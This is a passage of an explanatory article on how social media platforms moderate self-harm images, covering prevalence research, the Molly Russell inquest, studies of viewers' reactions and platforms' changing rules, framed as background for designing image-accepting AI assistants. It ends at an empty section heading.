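# What social media moderation of self-harm content teaches the design of assistants that receive images

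## Self-harm images online and the people they affect

Self-harm is the act of injuring or poisoning oneself on purpose. Some people who self-harm post about it on social media, and many others, a large share of them young, see those posts. Since about 2012, social media companies have deleted or blurred some of these posts, attached offers of help, and stopped recommending them to new viewers. These measures are meant to protect people who might see a post, but they have sometimes hurt the people who posted it. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude now accept photographs, so a person can show one of them a self-harm image in a conversation that no other user sees. The designers of these assistants have to decide what should happen then, and social media moderation is one of the few precedents they have.

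### Self-harm and suicide

British researchers mostly use the definition in *Terms used in this guideline*, the glossary to the self-harm guideline of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE): "intentional self-poisoning or injury irrespective of the apparent purpose of the act". This covers both suicide attempts and injuries that people inflict on themselves with no wish to die. Many surveys count only self-harm without suicidal intent, which psychiatrists call non-suicidal self-injury, but intent is hard to establish. In *Suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts and non-suicidal self-harm*, a chapter of England's official mental health survey, Butt, Randall and colleagues point out that people's own understanding of what they did can be ambiguous or change with hindsight, and someone judging a photograph has much less information than that.

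Most people who self-harm do not go on to die by suicide. In England, women are more likely than men to report self-harm or a suicide attempt, but men are three times more likely to die by suicide. Self-harm is still a warning sign. *Global adolescent self-harm (10–19 years)* cites research in which one in 200 adolescents who had been in hospital for self-harm died within three years. In the English survey, 83.1% of people who had self-harmed said they did it to relieve feelings such as anger, tension, anxiety or depression. The questionnaire offered only two reasons, and Butt and colleagues treat the answers as indicative.

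In that survey, 24.6% of 16- to 24-year-olds said they had at some time harmed themselves without suicidal intent (31.7% of women and 15.4% of men). The interviews ran from March 2023 to July 2024, and the sample of young people was small enough to leave a margin of error of roughly six points either side of the overall figure. In face-to-face answers alone, the share in this age group rose from 5.3% in 2000 to 21.2% in 2023/4. That increase is too large for sampling error to explain, though some of it may reflect a greater willingness to report self-harm.

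Survey estimates of how many young people self-harm vary, partly because the surveys differ in wording, age group and setting. *A Self-Harm Awareness Training Module for School Staff* cites a survey in which 34% of 15-year-olds in England had deliberately hurt themselves, up from 22% in 2014. *People in my life just play different roles* puts the share at around 39% of 17- to 24-year-olds in the UK, and the worldwide estimate for adolescents is about 17%. NICE's *Context*, the background note to its guidance, calls prevalence statistics unreliable because people sometimes hide self-harm. Only 10% to 20% of young people who self-harm go to hospital, and most rely on friends, so for some of them a post or message may be the only sign anyone sees.

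### Kinds of self-harm content

Self-harm content includes any image, video or text that shows, describes, encourages or discusses self-harm. Graphic images show the act or a fresh injury. Pictures that show healed scars may be about the scars or about something else, such as a day at the beach. Drawings and memes show no real body, and range from a comic strip about confiding in a friend to bleak jokes about hating oneself.

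Other labels describe the purpose of a post rather than what the picture shows. Instructions tell people how to injure themselves. Encouragement urges others to self-harm, or presents self-harm as romantic, deserved or inevitable. In a disclosure, a person reveals their own self-harm. Recovery posts are about stopping, or trying to. A post can easily have both kinds of label. A photograph of healed scars, for example, might be a disclosure, a recovery post or, with a different caption, encouragement. Much of the dispute over moderation comes from this overlap, because software and hurried reviewers can identify what a picture shows more readily than why someone posted it.

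Graphic images may be a small part of what people who self-harm post, though they dominate public discussion. *Visual content and thematic analyses of images shared on social media* (Bye, Trevillion and colleagues, 2026) drew on copies of social media data provided by patients aged 13 to 25, recruited from a London mental health trust. The researchers examined 99 images that 20 of these patients had posted within a week of an episode of self-harm. None showed self-harm. Four referred to self-harm or suicidal feelings in words, largely to encourage people to seek help, and one image explicitly rejected posting pictures of self-harm. Many of the rest were ordinary photographs of friends, outings and music. However, the participants chose which data to share, and nearly all the images came from Instagram in years when it already banned graphic ones. The study offers some evidence about what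 patients post under their own names, but very little about accounts devoted to self-harm.

### Who has a stake in a post

People who post about self-harm usually want to be heard. *How do Australian social media users experience self-harm and suicide-related content* (Robinson, La Sala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 3,549 people aged 15 and over, of whom 145 had posted or created content about self-harm or suicide. About a third of those 145 found it helpful, and a similar share said it had stopped them from self-harming. But 22.1% called it harmful, and 26.2% said it increased their desire to self-harm. Respondents who had sought support on social media most often said they went there because it was free and easy to reach, because they did not want to worry friends and family, and because they wanted contact with people who had been through the same thing.

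Far more people see this content than post it. Just over half of the Australian sample (51.6%) had come across self-harm or suicide content, and only about a fifth of those had ever looked for it. Most of those who had seen it said it worsened their mood. Viewers' interests also differ. A friend may need to see a post to help. A stranger who also self-harms may feel less alone after seeing it, or may be encouraged to self-harm again. A child may not have wanted to see it at all.

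The platform is the third party, and its interests can conflict. It earns money from attention, so it ranks posts by how likely they are to hold each user's attention. It also wants to avoid harm to its users, scandal and regulation, and it has reasons to let people speak. Meta's *Inquest touching upon the death of Molly Russell* (2022), a letter from the company that owns Instagram, describes algorithms that show people what they are "likely to find the most interesting", and policies that balance expression against safety, privacy and dignity. The Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, argues that ranking by engagement serves the platforms' business models.

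Exposure harm is harm to people who see self-harm content. Exclusion harm is harm to people whose posts, accounts or requests a company removes, hides or refuses. A stricter rule tends to reduce exposure harm and increase exclusion harm, and it can do both to the same person, since many people both read and post.

Platforms can take four main measures. Removal deletes a post or an account, or blocks a tag or search term. A warning screen covers an image with a blur or notice that the user can usually click through. A help message offers a crisis line, advice or a prompt to contact a friend. Recommendation suppression leaves a post online but stops the platform's algorithm from suggesting it.

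No other user sees an image sent to a multimodal assistant, an AI system that accepts pictures as well as text and replies in conversation. Blurring or deleting the image therefore protects no stranger, and a person who photographs their own injury already knows what the picture shows. The sender gets a reply addressed to them within seconds, which someone posting to a feed may never receive. Most of the possible good and harm therefore comes from that reply. A refusal turns away a person who has just disclosed self-harm, perhaps for the first time, and a bad answer could encourage them or tell them how to injure themselves more seriously.

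### The death of Molly Russell

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from Harrow in London, died on 21 November 2017, and her case did more than any other to bring these questions to the British public's attention. Andrew Walker, the senior coroner for North London, held the inquest, a public hearing that establishes how someone died but cannot assign civil or criminal liability. In his *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths*, Walker described her as flourishing at school and keen on the performing arts, and wrote that her depression had worsened into a depressive illness.

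The hearing took place in September 2022, nearly five years after her death, and much of the work in between went into finding out what she had seen. According to the Molly Rose Foundation, which her family and their friends set up, the coroner formally requested data from five services in December 2019. Pinterest supplied more than 9,000 pages, which included images she had only paused on. Meta at first gave only six months of her likes, saves and shares. Leigh Day's *Molly Russell’s family call for urgent changes to online safety* (2022), a statement from the family's solicitors, adds that over 1,200 more Instagram posts arrived less than a month before the inquest began. The legal team estimated that Meta's evidence covered between 5% and 10% of what she saw on Instagram in those months.

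Molly Russell saved, shared or liked 16,300 Instagram posts in the last six months of her life, according to *Molly Russell*, the BBC's report from the hearing. About one in eight of them, 2,100 posts, concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. The Molly Rose Foundation counts self-harm material on 51 of the 183 days and suicidal material on 84. Some of it was graphic. There were also memes that promoted self-hatred and hiding one's feelings, as the family's lawyer recalls in Leigh Day's *A family’s battle against the tech giants*. Some material reached her without her looking for it. The foundation's day-by-day account, *Molly’s Inquest*, mentions an email from Pinterest with the subject "10 depression pins you might like". Similar emails kept coming after she died.

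As well as reading posts, she wrote about her worsening depression on a secret Twitter account, according to the BBC's *In her own words*. Walker found that she also appealed to celebrities for help, "not realising there was little prospect of a reply".

Pinterest and Meta both sent executives to testify. Judson Hoffman of Pinterest admitted that the site had not been safe when Molly used it, and said that he would not show the material to his own children. Elizabeth Lagone, Meta's head of health and wellbeing, defended most of the posts she was shown in court. Instagram's rules in 2017 allowed posts about self-harm and suicide that helped people come together for support, and prohibited posts that encouraged or promoted either. The family's barrister, Oliver Sanders, asked her whether each post encouraged suicide or self-harm. She conceded that two broke the rules, and apologised that Molly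 had seen them. She said the others were complicated, and often a cry for help.

*After a 14-year-old Instagram user's suicide, Meta apologizes* (Mellor, 2022) reports that Lagone called the posts "by and large admissive", meaning that the people who posted them were recounting their own struggles. Experts had told Instagram "overwhelmingly" that it should not take such posts down, because removal would add to the stigma and shame these people already felt, and some viewers "might find solace" in learning they were not alone. When the coroner pressed her on whether the material was safe, she said it was. He told her "You run a business" and asked who had given the company permission to make such decisions for children.

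So Meta had classed as disclosure much of what the family saw as encouragement. Its concern for the people posting may have been sincere, since a third of the posters in the Australian survey said that posting helped them. But Molly was also a viewer, and a child. The reasons for letting a struggling adult tell their followers about self-harm do little to justify software that gathers hundreds of such posts and delivers them to a depressed 14-year-old. Instagram gave up part of Meta's position in 2019, when it banned graphic images of self-harm even from people describing their own difficulties.

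The court also heard from Navin Venugopal, a child psychiatrist whom the coroner had appointed as an independent expert. He said the material would have made her feel more hopeless, and that he could not sleep well for weeks after viewing it.

On 30 September 2022 Walker concluded that Molly had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of on-line content". He found that the material she had viewed had probably contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". This is the ordinary threshold for a contributing cause at an English inquest, and is much weaker than a finding that the posts were the main cause. He also could not have cleanly separated their effect from that of an illness she already had. He was more definite that the platforms' algorithms had produced "binge periods" of images, video and text, some of which were "selected and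 provided without Molly requesting them".

His report to the government and the companies two weeks later listed six concerns. Five were about children's access and parents' oversight, including the lack of age checks and the lack of separation between adults and children. The other was the use of algorithms to supply content together with adverts. Meta replied in December 2022 that it now held recommended posts to a stricter standard than posts it only allowed, because recommendations come from accounts the user has not chosen to follow.

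## What seeing self-harm images does to people

Walker reached his finding about Molly Russell from thousands of pages of records on a single girl. Researchers who study viewers in general rely on interviews, surveys and online comments, mostly from people who already self-harm. Many of these people say the images have made their self-harm worse, some say the images have helped them, and a few report both, depending on the day. It is still unknown how much of this the images themselves cause. If they cause harm mainly because viewers copy what they see, the danger lies in the detail of a picture, but if they do so by making self-harm seem ordinary, the number of posts may matter more than what any one of them shows.

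### Two reviews of the research

Marchant, Hawton and colleagues, in *Impact of Web-Based Sharing and Viewing of Self-Harm–Related Videos and Photographs* (2021), reviewed research on young people published up to February 2019. They found 19 studies, reported in 20 articles, and rated 11 of the articles high quality, seven moderate and two low. Twelve of the studies mainly analysed online content, and four tested professionally made videos, most of them for suicide prevention. Only three collected people's own accounts of what seeing or sharing self-harm images did to them, from 21 young people in Wales who had self-harmed, 17 people who made creative work about self-injury, and 52 users of a self-injury forum.

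*Viewing self-harm images on the internet and social media platforms* (Susi, Glover-Ford and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 studies with data on the effects of viewing such images, found through searches up to January 2022. Seven were quantitative, seven were qualitative and one used mixed methods. All 15 contained evidence of harm and nine also contained evidence of some protective effect, but none could show that the images caused either.

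The tally of 15 to nine does not measure how common or how serious the harm is, because a study counts as evidence of harm if some of its participants described harm, however many did not. In 11 of the 15 studies, the participants had a history of self-harm or suicidal feelings, and Susi and colleagues think this may be one reason why harm predominated. Most participants were white, Western and female. Most of the qualitative studies were of high quality, but most of the quantitative studies, which had larger samples, were rated low or medium. Five studies appear in both reviews, so the second is only partly an independent check on the first.

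### What viewers say in surveys

In May 2018 Florian Arendt, Sebastian Scherr and Dan Romer surveyed 729 American adults aged 18 to 29, more than 80% of them women. *Self-harm Images on Instagram Associated with Subsequent Self-harm in Viewers*, a summary by Romer's research centre, the Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports that 43% had seen a post showing self-harm on Instagram. Of those, 59% said it had disturbed them, and 32% said it had led them to hurt themselves in the same or a very similar way. The researchers recruited people through gaming websites and told them the survey was partly about suicide, which may have attracted people with a personal reason to answer.

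The highest figures come from a 2022 survey that Swansea University ran as part of a programme by Samaritans, a British suicide prevention charity. Marchant, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, analysed answers from 5,294 people, excluding anyone who had never seen self-harm material online. Their average age was just under 19, and 95% had self-harmed. About three quarters of those who had self-harmed said that content they saw had led them to harm themselves more severely, and about three quarters said they had done the same or something very similar to what they saw. Just over a third of all respondents said the content worsened their mood, 1.5% said it improved their mood, and 52.8% said the effect depended on how they were feeling at the time.

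The Australian survey by Robinson and colleagues gives a much lower estimate of how many people self-harm because of what they see, but not of how many feel worse. Of those who had viewed self-harm and suicide content, 63.3% said it worsened their mood, well above the Swansea figure, and 3.2% said it improved their mood. The Australian results include no answer for people whose reaction depended on how they were feeling, which may explain part of the difference from Swansea. Among respondents who had self-harmed, only 16.9%, or 91 people, said they had ever done so because of something they saw, and 63 of them said they had done it in the same or a similar manner. Those 63 people are about 3% of the 1,831 who answered questions about how such content affected them, compared with 32% in the American survey.

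Age explains part of this gap. In Australia, the odds of attributing self-harm to online content were about four times as high for young people as for adults. Recruitment probably explains more. The Swansea team recruited through a register of volunteers for self-harm research and through social media campaigns, and said its results were not meant to generalise to the wider population. None of these percentages measures the risk of self-harm for a randomly chosen teenager who sees an image. The Australian figure probably comes closest, because the survey included many people with no history of self-harm, but it still depends on people knowing why they hurt themselves.

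### How images might cause harm

The most direct possible effect of a picture is an urge to self-harm. Participants in all three interview and questionnaire studies in the 2021 review described this, including about a third of the forum users. Jacob, Evans and Scourfield (2017) conducted the interviews in Wales for *The influence of online images on self-harm*. Some interviewees reacted physically to pictures, or found that a picture brought back memories of their own self-harm. Nearly three quarters of the interviewees said that images, more than conversation, were their main reason for going online in connection with self-harm. In the other studies, people found graphic pictures of injuries more triggering than pictures of healed scars. The makers of creative work said that an image could strengthen an existing urge but had little effect on them when they were in a good mood.

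These accounts are fairly consistent, and the qualitative studies behind them are mostly sound, but they come from people with a history of self-harm, whose memories a picture can revive. There is also a little evidence that does not depend on people explaining their own behaviour. Susi and colleagues cite work by Cha and colleagues in which people's mood fell further after viewing self-harm images than after reading words about self-harm, particularly among women and girls, though a drop in mood does not amount to an urge to self-harm.

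A stronger claim is that people imitate what they see. The surveys seem to support this, and some of the Welsh interviewees described trying to reproduce what was in a picture. But the pictures online mostly show the kind of self-harm that is already most common among young people outside hospital, so a person who sees a picture and later self-harms will often appear to have copied it even if they did not.

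Two teams looked for imitation without asking people about it. They used time-series analysis, which tests whether events bunch together or become more frequent after a possible cause. Marchant and colleagues report that neither team found an effect. In Germany, Brown and colleagues collected 2,826 self-harm pictures posted on Instagram over four weeks. Pictures showing injuries drew about twice as many comments as those without, and more severe injuries drew more, so attention could have been rewarding people for posting. But the timing of the posts showed no sign that one picture prompted others. In Ontario, Canada, researchers analysed nearly 4.8 million emergency department visits by patients aged 11 to 17. They found no rise in visits related to suicide or self-harm after the death of a young person whose video about bullying and self-harm had been widely publicised.

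Both tests could easily have missed a real effect. A user can come across a months-old Instagram picture, so imitation need not produce a cluster within four weeks. The German team also measured posts, and most people who self-harm never post about it. The Canadian team studied a different province from the one where the young person had died and coverage was heaviest. Emergency records leave out self-harm that never reaches a hospital, and most hospital cases involve poisoning, which the pictures rarely show. The same review mentions later research that found an increase in adolescent suicides after the release of *13 Reasons Why*, a television drama about a girl's suicide. This suggests some portrayals can lead to imitation, but a series with a huge audience and a single release date is very different from a steady supply of pictures. Susi and colleagues call the evidence on contagion from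 the German study and Arendt's survey somewhat contradictory.

Normalisation is a slower effect, in which a person who sees a great deal of self-harm content may come to believe that self-harm is more common than it is, or a reasonable way to cope. The young people in Wales described this, and so did members of an online self-injury community studied by Baker and Lewis. Of 89 message board posts responding to a gallery of photographs, 51.7% called the photographs unhelpful, some because they made self-harm seem normal or glamorous, and 44.9% called them helpful. This is evidence that people who self-harm worry about normalisation. To show that it happens, researchers would need to measure people's beliefs before and after they saw the content, and most of the studies in the 2023 review did not set out to test any mechanism. Normalisation could also support recovery. Of 86 widely shared self-injury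 images that Seko and Lewis examined, 32 showed scars or healing, and some carried messages of hope.

In five of the 15 studies, some viewers described comparing the severity of other people's self-harm with their own. A few felt proud when theirs seemed worse, and others felt they had failed, or had no right to call themselves unwell, when it seemed milder. Some said the comparison had pushed them to hurt themselves more seriously. The finding appears in all three studies in which researchers asked young people about their own experience, which makes it one of the better-supported mechanisms, at least for people who already self-harm.

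### Company and relief

The best evidence of benefit concerns loneliness. In eight of the 15 studies that Susi and colleagues reviewed, people found support around self-harm images or felt less alone because of them, often when they had nobody to talk to offline. Some said this reduced their urges. But eight studies, seven of which had also reported these benefits, found that this closeness could keep self-harm going. Members of these communities sometimes told each other that self-harm was an acceptable way to cope, or that people who did not self-harm would never understand. One person whom Marchant and colleagues interviewed for the Swansea project had kept a recovery account, a separate profile for posts about getting better. It had helped them feel less alone, but also kept them absorbed in their illness and made them competitive.

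The support is also of mixed quality. The 2021 review includes a study of Tumblr, a blogging site then popular with people who self-harmed, in which 127 posts asked for or gave advice. Of these, 52 offered something positive, 32 gave advice that could do harm, and 17 suggested professional help.

Participants in three of the studies also said that looking at images relieved an urge, which researchers call vicarious relief. Nearly half of the forum users' statements about their reactions described comfort or calm. Others said that pictures of severe injuries put them off self-harm. These reports are weak evidence that images protect anyone, because they concern the short term and an urge that faded while someone was looking at pictures might have faded anyway. The same people could find an image calming on one occasion and triggering on another, so neither they nor a moderator could predict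 its effect. Nobody has shown that the relief lasts or reduces self-harm over months or years.

### Following people over time

Because a single survey cannot show whether the images or the self-harm came first, Arendt's team questioned the same 729 people twice, a month apart. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, those who had seen self-harm on Instagram by the first survey were more likely to report self-harm at the second, and had more suicidal thoughts and a higher risk of suicide. These differences remained after the researchers allowed for earlier self-harm, but loneliness, abuse or worsening depression could still explain them.

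*Trajectories of Persistent Exposure to Self-Harm–Encouraging Websites and Subsequent Mental Health Outcomes* (Mitchell, Gewirtz-Meydan and Banyard, 2026), a larger study, followed 2,197 Americans aged 13 to 22 for about a year. Participants reported at the start and the end whether they had seen websites that encouraged suicide, self-injury or disordered eating. The question was about websites, not images specifically, and participants decided for themselves what counted as encouragement. About two thirds reported seeing none either time, and 18.5% reported seeing them both times.

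The researchers then looked at people who had not injured themselves in the two weeks before the first survey. They estimated that 25.7% of those who reported seeing the websites both times had injured themselves in the two weeks before the last survey, compared with 10.2% of those who never reported seeing them. The odds ratio was 3.14 (95% confidence interval 2.05 to 4.80), where 1 would mean no difference between the groups. The calculation allowed for age, sex, gender and sexual minority identity, income, depression, anxiety, suicidal thoughts and disordered eating. The odds ratio for suicidal thoughts was smaller, at 1.88.

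The two-week window weakens this result, because someone who had injured themselves a month before the first survey would have counted as free of self-injury. They might then have returned to it within the year for reasons unrelated to any website. The order of events is clearest for people who had seen the websites before the first survey but not in the following year. Their odds ratio for self-injury was 1.68, with an interval from 0.90 to 3.13, which is consistent with anything from no effect to a large one. Some of them may have seen the websites years earlier, since the first survey asked whether they had ever seen them.

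Another finding counts against simple imitation. Seeing websites that encouraged suicide had no clear link with later suicidal thoughts, but people who reported seeing them in both surveys had about five times the odds of later self-injury. If people were copying what they read, a website's subject should be most closely linked to thoughts or behavior of the same kind. General distress fits the pattern better, because it leads people to several kinds of website and shows itself in several ways. Mitchell and colleagues treat these extra analyses as exploratory and suggest that repeated exposure may be a sign of vulnerability rather than a cause of it.

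Researchers can reduce errors of memory by questioning people every day or every week. They can also compare each person's worse weeks with their better ones, which removes the influence of anything that stays constant, such as a difficult childhood. *Emotional Responses to Social Media and Non‐Suicidal Self‐Injury Among Adolescents* (2026) summarises several recent studies of this type. Hamilton and colleagues linked viewing self-harm content online with weekly measures of both urges to self-injure and self-injury itself. Goreis and colleagues studied adolescents who self-injure and linked bad online experiences of any kind with more stress, lower mood and stronger urges in daily life. *Navigating the Algorithm* (2026), a review of research on adolescents and social media, reports that among young people who self-injure, bad online experiences were more closely linked with urges than stressful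 offline events were.

The weekly results are harder to explain entirely by fixed differences between people who see the content and people who do not. However, a bad week could still lead someone both to look for images and to self-harm.

*Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* (Sumner, Ferguson and colleagues, 2021) used records from software that American schools use to monitor pupils' online activity, rather than self-report. Among 227 young people, it compared those whose activity had set off a severe alert about suicide or self-harm with those whose activity had not. Milder self-harm content was more common in the earlier records of those with a severe alert, but so were bullying, violence, drugs, hate speech, sexual content and swearing. Young people with several of these were at the greatest risk of a severe alert. In these records, self-harm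 content looks like one part of a troubled life online, and its effect would be hard to separate from that of the rest. The study also measured alerts from the same software rather than actual injuries.

### Young people who died by suicide

Research on deaths uses investigators' records rather than self-reports, so it is limited to what investigators thought to look for. In *Online harms?*, Rodway, Tham and colleagues (2023) studied suicides among people aged 10 to 19 in the UK from 2014 to 2016. They obtained information on 544 of the 595 deaths, mostly from inquests. In 128 cases, or 24%, the records mentioned what they call suicide-related online experience, which includes searching for information about suicide, visiting websites that may have encouraged it, posting about suicidal feelings, and being bullied online. Searching was the most common, at 13% of the deaths, followed by posting,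 at 10%. The researchers did not record whether the young people had viewed self-harm images.

Among the young people who died, this kind of online experience was more common in girls than boys (odds ratio 1.87, interval 1.23 to 2.85) and in those who identified as LGBT (2.35, interval 1.10 to 5.05). Those with such experience were also more likely to have self-harmed, to have lost someone close to them, to be isolated, or to have a mental or physical illness. The study had no control group of living teenagers, so it cannot show whether online experience raised anyone's risk of suicide.

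The 24% could be too low. In most of the other 416 cases, the records did not mention online activity, and the researchers counted these cases as having none. Some investigators had not searched the young person's devices, and some histories had been deleted. However, posting about suicidal feelings may be a plea for help, and a search may follow a decision already made. Rodway and colleagues describe the causal role of online experience as unclear.

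### Why the cause is hard to establish

People who are already at risk go looking for self-harm content. Most of the young people Jacob and colleagues interviewed had begun to self-harm before they used the internet in connection with it, and some looked for images when they already intended to hurt themselves. A few had instead been looking for advice or support when images appeared, and they saw this as a catalyst for their own self-harm. Someone may also seek out images because they feel bad and then feel worse for having seen them. A survey that records only who has seen images and who has self-harmed does not show which of these happened, and following up a month or a year later only partly solves the problem.

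Most of the outcomes are self-reported, and the most striking figures rest on people's explanations of their own behaviour. A person who remembers seeing a picture and then hurting themselves may believe that the picture led them to do it. They may be right, but they cannot know what they would have done without seeing it. People can also fail to notice an influence, especially a gradual one such as normalisation.

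Scientists would usually study questions like these by randomly assigning some people to see the images and others not to, then comparing how many in each group went on to self-harm. No ethics committee should approve that experiment, because it would put participants at risk of self-harm. Brief studies like the one by Cha and colleagues can measure immediate changes in mood, but that is about as far as researchers can go in exposing people to the images. It would be easier to defend an experiment in which a platform showed less self-harm content to a random selection of users and checked whether they fared better than everyone else. Researchers would need the company's cooperation and some way to learn about self-harm that happens offline.

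Susi and colleagues recommend diary studies and other frequent sampling. They also propose a model in which the effect of an image depends on the viewer's history and mood, the type of image, whether the viewer meant to see it, and what other people say about it. The model fits the mixed results, but it has so many conditions that it would fit almost any result. For now it is more useful as a list of things to measure than as an explanation.

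### Accidental and repeated viewing

Most people who see self-harm content did not go looking for it. In the American survey, 80% of those who had seen self-harm on Instagram said they came across it by accident. Marchant and colleagues found that 82.9% of the Swansea respondents had seen self-harm content they had not searched for, even though nearly all of them had self-harmed. About 43% said their viewing was always or often accidental, and 28% said it was often or mostly intentional. When they first saw such content, 68.8% were between 11 and 14, and 17.4% were 10 or younger. Accidental viewing here includes seeing posts that an algorithm recommended, which a later section discusses.

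People who look on purpose are more likely to come back. Among participants in the study by Mitchell and colleagues who had seen such a website, those who at first saw one by accident had about a quarter of the others' odds of reporting one again a year later (odds ratio 0.28). Those with a deliberate reason had nearly three times the odds (2.75). Their reasons included privacy, embarrassment and having nobody offline who could answer their questions, so these young people may have been using the websites as a poor substitute for talking to someone.

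Researchers know most about how these images affect people who self-harm, many of whom seek the images out. Much less is known about people who see them by accident, and Susi and colleagues describe the effect on people who do not self-harm as unknown. It would be a mistake either to apply the Swansea figures to those viewers or to assume that the images do them no harm.

Studies also tend to record whether people saw self-harm images, but not how many. The number may matter, because normalisation should grow with the quantity of posts, and repeated viewing might dull the fear or disgust that holds some people back. In one study in the 2023 review, people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or behaviour found images of suicide less threatening than other people did. This might be because they had seen more of them, or the difference might have been there from the start. Participants in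 the website study who reported exposure in both surveys fared worst, but two surveys a year apart cannot show how much anyone saw in between.

No study in the 2023 review could establish how long the effects of viewing self-harm images last or whether they change over time. Research on the effect of a single image is therefore a poor guide to how months of such posts affect someone like Molly Russell.

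## Finding and removing images and posts

Social media companies began removing self-harm content years before researchers had much evidence about its effects. Their rules about what people may post have grown stricter since 2012, and software now does much of the work of finding posts that break them. Outsiders still cannot tell how much forbidden material the companies miss, or how often they delete posts that broke no rule.

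### From upload to appeal

A platform usually learns about a post from a user's report or from a classifier, software that scores how likely an image or text is to belong to a category such as self-harm. The company chooses a threshold, and any post that scores above it goes on to the next stage. With a lower threshold, the classifier catches more self-harm content but also flags more harmless posts.

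TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing with the state's attorney general, describes the later stages. Software checks each post's images, audio, title, description and keywords before it appears. If the software finds a possible violation, it sends the post to a human moderator or, when its confidence is high, removes the post automatically. Otherwise, the post goes up. TikTok reserves automatic removal for clear-cut violations, giving nudity and youth safety as examples, and does not say whether self-harm counts. A post that passes the first check can still be reviewed later if a user reports it or it attracts a lot of views. TikTok tells people why it removed their post, and they can appeal to a moderator. It also uses moderators' decisions to improve the software, which may therefore repeat their common mistakes.

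A similar process at Meta failed at almost every stage for two Instagram posts about eating disorders, which Meta covers in the same policy as self-harm. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes both cases in its ruling *Eating Disorder Awareness Posts* (2025). In 2023, one user posted photographs of themselves with a caption about their own eating disorder and their gratitude for support. Meta's software flagged the post more than two years later, in March 2025. A reviewer looked at the whole post and decided that it presented eating disorders positively, and Meta took it down.

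The other user, who identifies as a mental health professional, had posted a series of images with advice on how to talk about people who look underweight. The software flagged the third image the next day. The reviewer could see only that image, which advised people against certain remarks, and decided it encouraged eating disorders. Meta removed the image, put a severe strike on the account, and barred the user from live streaming and advertising for 30 days.

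Both users appealed, and in each case the first reviewer found nothing wrong with the post. Meta then sent the posts to a second reviewer, whose software failed to load the pictures. Although the only completed review had gone in the users' favour, Meta upheld both removals. It restored the posts after the Oversight Board took up the cases. The Board asked Meta 14 questions about its policy and enforcement, and Meta answered none, so nobody outside the company knows how many other appeals failed in the same way. Two cases that the Board chose for review cannot show how common such errors are, but they do show that a human check is of little use if the reviewer sees only one picture from a series, or none.

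### How the rules changed

The first rules banned encouraging self-harm. In February 2012 Tumblr announced it would ban blogs that promoted or glorified self-harm. The picture-sharing site Pinterest followed with a ban, effective 6 April, on content that explicitly encouraged "self-harm or self-abuse", according to TechYes' *Pinterest new terms of service*. Rules like these still allowed people to post about their own self-harm as long as they did not encourage others to do it.

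Instagram drew much the same line, and until 2019 it let people post even graphic images as an "admission", the company's word for a disclosure. That position became hard to defend in January 2019, when Molly Russell's father spoke publicly about what she had seen. Gizmodo reported that Matt Hancock, the British health secretary, wrote to seven technology companies urging them to "purge this content once and for all". On 7 February he met Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and the company announced new rules.

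In *Partnering with Experts to Protect People from Self-Harm and Suicide* (2019), Facebook, Instagram's parent company, explained why it would remove some graphic images whatever the context. Experts had advised that these images could promote self-harm unintentionally, even when the person posting was describing their own difficulties or recovery. Moderators no longer had to work out why someone had posted a picture, only whether it was graphic, which is easier for them and for software. The drawback is that the rule treats a cry for help and an incitement the same way if the pictures are alike.

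The experts were less sure about healed scars and sad memes, and Facebook described the research on these as incomplete and sometimes conflicting. *Instagram curbs self-harm posts after teen suicide* (Chapman and Zaks, 2019) reports that Instagram would compromise by banning tags relating to self-harm and removing non-graphic posts from its search results and recommendations, but leaving the posts themselves online. Mosseri said that removing them could stigmatise people in distress, and Lagone later gave the same reason at the inquest. Some users still found that Instagram had blurred or removed pictures of their healed scars, a complaint discussed in the next section.

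In October 2019 Instagram extended the ban to drawings, memes, and scenes from films or comics that used graphic imagery. It also banned pictures of materials associated with self-harm, even if they showed no self-harm. In *Taking More Steps To Keep The People Who Use Instagram Safe*, Mosseri (2019) referred to advice from academics and charities but cited no research on whether a drawing affects viewers the same way a photograph does. He wrote that experts had also warned that friends and relatives might miss a cry for help if Instagram banned the whole subject.

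### Four companies' rules compared

By 2026, all four companies in the table below had banned or heavily restricted graphic images, but their other rules differed more. Meta's entries come from its *Suicide, self-injury and eating disorders* and YouTube's from its *Suicide, self-harm, and eating disorders policy*, both as of June 2026. TikTok's entries come from guidelines that took effect in September 2025 and were attached to its California filing. TikTok was due to replace them on 24 September 2026, according to Too Long Didn't Read's *Community Guidelines* (2026), a page that tracks changes to the guidelines. Pinterest's entries come from its *Community guidelines* as of November 2024.

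| | Graphic images | Healed scars | Drawings and memes | Recovery posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Removed in any context | Warning screen, adults only | Removed if they encourage self-harm or are graphic; bleak memes limited to adults | Allowed; upsetting images get a warning screen and are for adults only |
| TikTok | Banned | No specific rule | Allowed if they only mention self-harm; non-graphic images of it limited to adults and kept out of the main feed | Allowed if they mention no method |
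| YouTube | Banned, with possible exceptions for blurred, educational or artistic content | No specific rule | Judged case by case | Personal stories allowed |
| Pinterest | Removed or given limited distribution | No specific rule, but "triggering" images are restricted | No specific rule, but insensitive humour and negative self-talk are restricted | No specific rule |

Only Meta has a published rule for healed scars. On the other three services, a moderator has to decide whether a scar counts as showing self-harm, and two moderators could easily disagree. Meta's rule applies when someone shares a picture of such scars in connection with self-harm, suicide or recovery, so a holiday photograph in which a scar happens to be visible should fall outside it.

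The companies also disagree about how to treat disclosures of self-harm. Meta lets people write that they self-harm, shows those posts only to adults, and sends the person information about support. TikTok keeps descriptions of self-harm out of its main feed and away from children, and bans people from sharing plans to hurt themselves. Pinterest restricts suicidal thoughts and quotations, along with negative self-talk, which covers much of what an unhappy teenager might post. This rule may do less harm on Pinterest than it would on the other platforms, because people use Pinterest more to collect pictures than to confide in each other. The same rule on Instagram would silence many of the people Mosseri said he wanted to protect.

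Meta's reviewers also work from internal instructions that are more detailed than the public rules. According to the Oversight Board, a post about an eating disorder counts as a recovery post only if it contains a clear statement that the user has recovered or is recovering. People do not always think to include such a statement in a caption, and someone halfway through recovery may not want to say they are recovering.

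### How software recognises a self-harm image

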